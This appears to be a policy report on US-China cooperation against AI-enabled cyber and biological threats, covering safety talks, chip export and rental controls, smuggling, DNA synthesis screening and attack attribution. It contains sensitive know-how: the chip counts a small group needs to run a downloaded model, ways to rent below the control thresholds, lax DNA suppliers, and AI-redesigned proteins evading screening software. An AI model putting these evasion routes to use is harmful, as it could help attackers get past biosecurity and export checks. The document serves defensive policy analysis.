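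Qi would start with small, parallel steps, such as safeguards to keep AI models from giving dangerous chemical and biological answers, limited technical exchanges, and joint discussion of hypothetical crises. O'Hanlon supports sharing information on dangerous actors but doubts that it will be enough while the great powers prepare to use advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together. A dispute over the island could easily stop any of this work.

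### What the talks should aim at

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly, without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and how it reduces the risks. The talks would exclude three disputed subjects: chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open models. They argue that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and that Washington would be contradicting its own policy, where it praises open models for their "geostrategic value".

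Experts from the two countries could compare results from their tests for extreme AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Carnegie wants the talks to start with such testing.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safety measures depend on the other's. This works for measures a country would want to take anyway, such as protecting its laboratories from thieves. It works less well for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and third states, because one power's restrictions do little if the other remains a source. Each therefore needs to know that its rival will restrict supply too.

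Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Red lines would give the incident channel the thresholds it lacks. They would also restrict the two governments' own hackers, which may be why neither has offered any. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

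Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes furthest towards a bargain. He wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also favours tighter chip controls, which he would keep out of the safety talks. Chinese officials could easily see the two policies as one, since both would slow China down. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes that the dialogue consider the pace of frontier AI development.

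R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks and crisis channels but warns against accepting any enforceable limit, because other countries could use American restraint to catch up. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that also began with talks. Both partly support the warning, since Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after joining the convention. They are weaker evidence against limits that outsiders can check, such as a ban on publishing the weights of certain models.

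The choice between these positions depends largely on open-weight models. If the two countries exchanged testing methods, Chinese officials might conclude from their own results that a particular model is too dangerous to publish. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach could then achieve, without a bargain, what Bessent wanted in May. But if Chinese officials recognise the danger and still think the foreign market is worth more, only an offer or a threat is likely to change their decision. The most obvious offer is access to better chips, which MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not even consider.

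## Whether AI chip controls can reach third states and non-state actors

Bessent and He kept chip export controls out of their talks, but those controls are the main restriction Washington already places on other countries' AI. American officials designed them mostly to slow China. They can also hinder other governments that want to train a frontier model, but a small group needs only a few chips to run a model it has downloaded.

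### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a chip needs an export licence mainly by its speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, but the United States claims authority over it because its production relies on American technology.

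BIS then considers where the buyer is and who owns it. It weighs some buyers' applications case by case and presumes it will refuse others. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a licence even for chips it uses in another country.

For years, these rules did not cover renting chips remotely. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a subsidiary in Singapore to gain access to more than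 2,000 of these chips in Norway.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule partly by the danger that AI would help "both state and non-state actors" develop weapons of mass destruction, but the rule's limits applied to countries and large buyers. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) compares the rule's three tiers of countries to first class, coach and no ticket. The figures below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

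| Buyer | Limit, in advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Small orders in most other countries | About 1,700 without a licence, not counted towards the national cap |
| Ordinary buyers in those countries | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement |
| Companies there that met American security standards | 320,000 each over two years |

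The rule also restricted transfers of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover open-weight models, so it would not have stopped terrorists from downloading them.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which the chip industry and several friendly governments had opposed. That month Trump toured the Gulf and agreed to large chip sales. Under a preliminary deal, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the rule's basic cap per country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first big purchases, allowing the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

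David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that refusing to sell AI chips to the Gulf states would push them towards China. The United States had offered other countries research reactors in the 1950s for a similar reason. A cap meant to keep capabilities from third states is hard to maintain when some of those states are valuable partners.

The withdrawal also caused confusion about Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had used the withdrawal to buy advanced chips without licences. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that the older licence requirement still applied.

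### The H200 and the November rule

Trump also allowed some sales to China itself. In January, BIS began considering sales of the H200 and slower chips case by case, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026). An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American users. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

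This time Beijing restricted the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200s arrived in August under China's own import licences, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

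On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in more than 20 other places, most of them under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

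*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated purpose of the restrictions is to stop companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. Any effect on terrorists and criminals would be incidental.

### A government training its own model

Chip limits work best against a government that wants to train a frontier model, because that takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. Reproducing older capabilities takes much less computing. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the open model it released in December 2024. An order of 1,700 similar chips, which the Diffusion Rule exempted as small, could complete the same run in about ten weeks. A country with 50,000 chips could do nearly 40 times as much computing in 90 days.

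DeepSeek's figure leaves out its failed experiments, and few governments employ people who could repeat its work. Even so, the caps would mainly have kept other countries from catching up with the leading American laboratories, which were building far larger sites. The caps would not have stopped those countries from training a model that was dangerous but less capable than the American ones.

The current rules are narrower. North Korea cannot lawfully buy the chips, and Pakistan needs a licence because it belongs to another group of restricted countries. Either could instead download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the frontier.

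### A group renting chips abroad

The November rule applies above 12 million TPP, at one data centre or at several that work as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that in January 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 chips. At that ratio, 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, total six times the threshold. A gang that rents one server with eight H200s uses about 1 percent of the threshold.

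The gang could also register a company in a country the rule does not cover. Data centres must check who owns their customers, which might expose a crude front company. But they look for Chinese or Russian parent companies, which a terrorist cell does not have.

### A group running a downloaded model

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB). An H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs at least four chips. Four hold 564 GB, which leaves 64 GB of working space for the text the model is handling. Developers often keep some parameters at higher precision, so a real model might need five or six of the eight chips in a standard server.

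| Limit | Advanced chips | Copies of the model, at four chips each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rental threshold | About 760 | 190 |
| Small orders under the Diffusion Rule | About 1,700 | 425 |
| Basic national cap under the Diffusion Rule | 50,000 | 12,500 |

To stop this group, a limit would have to cover purchases of as few as four chips, which would burden almost every university and hospital that uses AI. Renting four chips would also be cheap, at $384 a day assuming a price of $4 per chip per hour.

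Chip controls could limit how much an attacker does at once. A state that wanted thousands of copies of an AI model searching for software flaws would need thousands of chips, enough for a supplier to notice. But a single copy can handle many requests at once, so a criminal group could run a sizeable campaign from one server.

### Checking users instead of countries

Other measures could target attackers directly, wherever they come from. The simplest is to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks, but Biden left office before the proposal became a rule.

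The US terms for selling H200 chips to China require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm Fenwick lists chemical and biological weapons work among the forbidden uses. A Chinese cloud company that wants the chips therefore has to agree to keep weapon makers off them. It also has to help the exporter give the US government a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places, which Beijing could reasonably regard as spying on its companies' customers.

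Fenwick describes another condition, that users will not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed to BIS. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not read it that way, because American export rules generally exempt published software. If BIS did apply the condition to published weights, chip licences would give Washington some influence over open-weight releases, though only over companies that still wanted the chips.

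Identity checks on cloud customers would stop careless attackers and leave evidence for the police. They would be weaker against someone with a stolen identity, and useless against someone who owns a server. A cloud company also usually cannot tell what a customer's private copy of a model is doing unless it inspects the customer's data.

#### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make exporters verify that chips have not gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chip as possible methods. In the signal method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds,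 the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version lets Commerce choose the method and requires inspections only to be "periodic", so someone who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

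Location checks could show that chips sold to a Malaysian company are in China or North Korea, but they would not show who is using a chip that is where it should be.

#### Reporting large training runs

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. European Union law still requires developers to notify regulators at a tenth of that level. Governments can learn from such reports who is about to have a powerful model, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

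Training-compute thresholds would not catch someone who alters a finished model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 300 million tokens when they tried to restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. Retraining a trillion-parameter model on that many tokens would take at most 1.8 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁸), about one 55,000th of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

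### Smuggling and the bills in Congress

Smugglers already get AI chips past export controls on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the scale of smuggling is poorly known. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced cases against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the middle estimate.

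The largest suspected case resembles Khan's business in its route and paperwork. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. Singapore has investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through the country to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

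If smugglers can supply Chinese companies with tens of thousands of chips, they can supply North Korea with a few hundred. A few hundred chips would be enough to run many copies of a downloaded model, but not to train a frontier model.

Congress is likely to tighten chip export rules. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Three of them had needed only his approval to be included, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The House has passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access. None of these bills had become law by December 4.

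### Whether China would join a supplier arrangement

A chip version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would need China as a member, because customers refused by American companies could otherwise buy from Chinese ones. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covers a report that Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, has built a 1-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home, so they would lose few export sales if Beijing agreed to limits now. But Beijing would be restricting an export business it hopes to build, and Huawei has already looked for buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

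The American rules also give China good reason to think it is their target. The H200 rule is meant to ensure that a buyer country's computing power does "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a goal unrelated to terrorism. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break American law. China would be very unlikely to join a group of suppliers whose leading member treated the use of China's main AI chips as illegal.

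North Korea is the most promising place for the United States and China to start. In December 2017 both voted for a Security Council resolution that bans exports of machinery and electrical equipment to the country, including servers and chips, so they have already agreed not to supply it. They could exchange the names of front companies that try to buy or rent chips for North Korea, although China's weaker enforcement of the sanctions since 2018 suggests that it might not act on the names.

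A joint standard for how cloud companies check their customers' identities might be easier to agree on than limits on chips. Chinese law already makes internet companies verify who their users are, so Beijing would not have to accept a new principle. Each government could enforce the standard on its own companies without giving the other a list of customers. It would also reach attackers who rent computing power, whereas a shared cap on chip exports would mostly reach governments.

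### Obstacle or leverage

Many people who favour cooperation think the chip controls undermine it. If Washington says it wants joint safety while trying to keep China's AI industry behind, Chinese officials will suspect that any safety request has the same aim. The November rule can only have strengthened that suspicion. It was published three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and the Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI talks, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to a BIS statement (2026).

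Concern for relations with China can also weaken enforcement of chip controls. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a suspected smuggling route, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The reply is that China talks because the United States is ahead, as Bessent claimed in May, and that the controls help keep it ahead. The controls have at least not prevented talks. Official meetings took place in 2024 and 2026 while the chip rules were in force, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead after the November rule. Lifting trade restrictions also helped Washington restore drug cooperation in 2023, so a restriction can be useful in bargaining.

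But Washington has leverage only if it is prepared to give Beijing something it wants. Beijing has refused to let in most of the H200s, which suggests that it would not concede much to get more of them. It might make concessions for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies have gone to some trouble to rent abroad. If the AI Overwatch Act passes this month, no president could offer those chips before mid-2028 in return for limits on Chinese open-weight models.

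## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A small group can run a downloaded AI model on a handful of chips, but to make a virus it would need physical ingredients as well as the model's advice. To build one from scratch, the group would probably have to order DNA from a company, which can check the order and the customer before shipping.

### Why an attacker may have to order DNA

A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code is often short. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, or nucleotides. Companies make DNA from a sequence the customer sends, and prices have fallen sharply. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that scientists spent $300,000 building poliovirus in 2002, and that the same material would now cost less than $1,000. Its authors, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, also had a short piece of the Ebola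 genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them why they wanted it.

A comparison of DNA orders with more than 200 other points at which someone could obstruct a biological attack found none as promising. A DNA sequence may reveal a great deal about the buyer's intentions, unlike a box of pipettes, which reveals almost nothing. Active Site's trial did not test the screening of DNA orders.

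Screening covers only some biological threats. Past attackers used organisms and toxins found in nature, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Someone who steals a live sample from a laboratory also does not need to order a genome.

### How companies screen

Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), of Tianjin University, describe the American procedure in *Mechanisms and Applications of Gene Synthesis Screening*. The DNA synthesis company first compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks the customer's employer, biosafety arrangements and intended use. If doubts remain, it holds the order and reports it to the authorities.

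Most matches come from legitimate orders, because vaccine researchers order pieces of dangerous viruses and harmless organisms share some genes with harmful ones. A person therefore has to review the matches, which costs more than running the software. The database is also never complete, because it can't include sequences that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

### Who makes the DNA and who screens

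IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. About 25 percent are American, 33 percent Chinese and 11 percent from the European Union. Major companies include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies in the United States, BGI and Tsingke in China, and GenScript, which has operations in both countries.

Estimates of how much of the industry screens orders depend on whether one counts capacity or suppliers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has claimed that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 suppliers, including makers of short strands, in which only 69 had a screening system that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising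 it.

A company that screens orders may do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's genome. Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. People in the field disputed the test's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding.

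Companies have little commercial reason to improve their screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that a voluntary system favours sellers who skip screening and save its modest cost. Investigators might also never trace the DNA used in an attack to its maker.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. Few are in use today, but IFP expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences. Manufacturers can build in a check that keeps the machine from starting until screening software has approved the job. Cryptographic methods can make this work even without an internet connection. Adding the check before sale is much easier than altering thousands of machines later, but according to IFP nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

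### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the four main jurisdictions yet requires every DNA maker in its market to screen.

| | Rule or standard | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 5, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Nobody yet; adoption expected in 2027 |
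| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody |
| Industry consortium | Common protocol, third version, 2024 | About 40 member companies, by choice |
| International Organization for Standardization | ISO 20688-2:2024 | Nobody, unless a government or buyer adopts it |

The American policy regulates DNA suppliers indirectly, through their federally funded customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

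CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a policy under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems. The policy replaced a framework that let suppliers vouch for their own screening. NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to an estimate cited in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Experts quoted by Wang Fang of *China Science Daily* (2026) say the policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages makers to buy them back. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers.

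The European proposal goes further and would cover every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that in August Britain was considering a law on screening and customer checks. In China, BGI and Tsingke have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen orders.

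International law may already require states to control synthetic DNA. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention and Resolution 1540 together impose this duty, and that states should meet it through screening. The United States and China accept both texts, so an agreement could present screening as a way to carry out an existing duty.

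### Whether AI-designed proteins get past the software

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles a known threat. AI design tools can propose a protein that has a different sequence but might do the same thing as a known threat, and the software could miss it.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening tools that DNA companies use. The team, led by Microsoft, worked only on computers and made none of the harmful proteins. The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions, and thousands passed. Donlon reports that after the toolmakers repaired their software, it caught 97 percent of the sequences the team considered most dangerous.

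The researchers privately told the toolmakers about the weakness and helped them fix it before publishing, as is common in software security. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes how companies and outside experts worked together on the repair. Even after the repair, the researchers withheld the most sensitive data, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, controls who may see it.

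The 3 percent that still passed is hard to interpret, because a design that looks dangerous on a computer may not work. According to IFP, when researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. In a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested the four repaired tools on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments of only 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientist and helped lead the original study, so he was partly checking his own team's work.

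For now, redesign is probably a smaller problem than companies that don't screen at all, since an attacker who finds such a company doesn't need to disguise the order. That could change as design tools improve. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark that identifies a protein as AI-designed without spoiling its function, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this watermark as an aid to screening. But a watermark helps only if the design tool adds one, and users of open-weight tools could leave it out.

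### A joint standard for the United States and China

DNA screening requires less of the two powers than most of the restrictions they might agree on. It would not require China to give up its open-weight models or the United States to sell China better chips. Neither would have to deny friendly governments anything valuable, because legitimate laboratories everywhere could still buy DNA.

Experts from American and Chinese organisations requested mandatory screening of orders and customers in their biosecurity statement of February 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those who asked Congress for an American law. The law was easy for them to support because it would apply to other companies, but leading American DNA makers signed the request too.

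The main weakness of screening is that an attacker needs only one lax supplier. IFP replies that partial coverage can still work if attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen and if companies report the orders they refuse. It compares this to a hidden tracking device for cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had the device, so thefts fell sharply in American cities where it went on sale, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one.

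A simple calculation shows how much depends on reporting. It assumes that every company in the listed places screens and catches 90% of dangerous orders, that no company elsewhere does, and that the attacker picks companies at random.

| Where companies screen | Share of gene makers | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 78% | Over 99% |
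| United States and China | 58% | 48% | 96% |
| United States, China and EU | 69% | 38% | 91% |
| IFP's target | 80% | 28% | 81% |

The last column assumes that nobody follows up a refused order. If the police visit the attacker after the first refusal, the attacker may never place a second order, and the third column is the better guide. In IFP's more elaborate model, patchy screening has little benefit, but results improve rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would bring coverage just into that range, and the European law would raise it close to the 70 to 80 percent at which IFP expects a meaningful reduction in risk.

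These figures also assume that the attacker does not know which companies are lax. The American policy weakens that assumption, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers need such a list to follow the rules, but IFP warns that public lists also help attackers identify which suppliers to avoid. A law that covered every seller in a country would largely remove the problem.

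### Cost, privacy and control of the data

Customer checks are the main expense of screening. One study cited by IFP found that a check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and that the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. For a typical gene order of $70 to $210, AI assistance would cut the cost of a check from between 7 and 20 percent of the price to less than 2 percent. Returning customers may not need a full check each time. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic, which nobody knows well.

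Privacy is a more serious objection. An order can reveal what a drug company or university is working on years before it publishes. DNA suppliers can run free screening software on their own computers, so they don't have to send most sequences to anyone else. They still have to keep records and report suspicious customers, and under the new American policy, screening services will also report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI.

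Using American screening systems would worry Beijing more than the cost. Wang and colleagues object that these systems build in American export-control lists, so a foreign company that adopts them ends up enforcing American trade policy on its customers. They also think Chinese law might treat order data as too important to send abroad without a security review. They want China to build its own screening system and help write international standards. Mehta and Hopkins would rather rely on market access, since American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases and foreign sellers would have to follow American rules to reach them. That would work on large Chinese exporters but not on a small company that sells only in China.

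A joint standard could address the Chinese objection by specifying the results of screening instead of the software. Each government would require its companies to detect orders for an agreed set of dangerous sequences and to verify customers, using its own systems and keeping its own records. The set would cover pathogens that both countries already regulate and leave out export blacklists. A Chinese screening law might remain in force through a dispute with Washington, as the 2019 fentanyl controls did.

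The two governments could check compliance without seeing each other's records. A neutral body such as IBBIS could place test orders with companies in both countries and tell each government which of its own companies had failed. Both governments would have to authorise the orders in advance, so that the testers did not risk arrest, and keep the timing secret from the companies.

Test orders would not reveal a customer who splits purchases between American and Chinese sellers. Companies would have to pool information about orders to notice this, and Mehta and Hopkins think mistrust between the two countries already discourages companies from sharing even the names of suspicious customers. The two governments could start by exchanging information only about orders that companies had refused and could not explain, which would expose very little legitimate research.

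## Joint investigation of who carried out an attack

DNA screening and other supplier controls will sometimes fail, and Washington and Beijing would then need to find out who carried out the attack. Either government may mistake a terrorist attack for the other's work, and a state may pose as a criminal. The Russian military's NotPetya malware, for example, demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. With AI, an apparent attack may also be an accident, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that governments may find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

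An agreement also depends on attribution, because neither power can punish the other for supplying or sheltering attackers unless it can identify them.

A clue is stronger evidence when it is harder to fake. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that the rival attacked, then find a clue that would appear in 90 percent of the rival's attacks. If 30 percent of other attackers would plant the same clue, the chance that the rival is guilty rises only to 43 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.42). If the clue is so hard to fake that only 1 percent would plant it, the chance rises to 96 percent.

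### The false clues at the 2018 Olympics

On February 9, 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began wiping computers that supported the Games. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, visitors could not print tickets, and at one resort the malware disabled the ski lifts. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes the confusion over who was responsible. One security company saw links to Chinese hackers, another found similarities to North Korean code, and anonymous American officials blamed Russian military intelligence.

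Kaspersky, itself a Russian company, then found what looked like proof that North Korea was responsible. Programs built with common Microsoft tools contain a hidden record of the tools used. The record in the Olympic malware exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and didn't match any other file Kaspersky knew of.

The record was forged. It listed a much older version of the Microsoft tools than the one used to build the program, so someone must have copied it from the North Korean malware. Kaspersky also found a second version of the program, apparently built in a hurry after the attack began, in which the attackers had left the genuine record in place.

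Exposing the forgery did not reveal who the attackers were. They had used a server in Argentina, bought through a Bulgarian reseller by someone who used a privacy service in Norway to hide their identity. A related web address had Swedish contact details, and its owner's email address led to a network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended.

American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) acknowledges help from authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain, and from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. Demers, the official who announced the charges, said the attackers had tried to frame North Korea. The case has not gone to trial. A government that wanted to retaliate within a week of the attack would have had little to rely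 on except conflicting theories and a forged clue.

### Evidence after a biological attack

After a biological attack, investigators can compare the pathogen's genome with those of known strains. Two samples that differ by only a few mutations probably have a recent common ancestor. Investigators also look for signs of engineering, such as stretches of DNA that laboratories often use as tools. These signs suggest that someone altered the organism, but their absence doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker could use a natural strain. Laboratory records can show who had the strain and when they worked with it.

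The FBI used all three methods after someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators in the autumn of 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and some early news reports linked the attack to Iraq. But the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used in research.

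Microbiologists noticed that some colonies grown from the spores looked unusual, and geneticists identified the mutations responsible. The FBI tested for four of these mutations in more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from American and foreign laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to one flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

More than 100 people could have had access to the flask's contents, so genetics alone could not identify the attacker. The FBI relied on laboratory records and other circumstantial evidence against Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The FBI had earlier pursued a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded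 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

The FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters lasted more than eight years, although the American government could search its own laboratories and compel witnesses to testify. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI concluded was responsible, had submitted a sample from his flask that lacked the mutations investigators later found in the flask. A foreign government could submit the wrong sample, or none, and the FBI would have no way to search its laboratories.

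#### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Laboratories that engineer DNA tend to reuse favourite parts and methods, so their work has a recognisable style. Researchers have trained software to detect this style in plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use as tools. The plasmids came from Addgene, a non-profit collection in Massachusetts.

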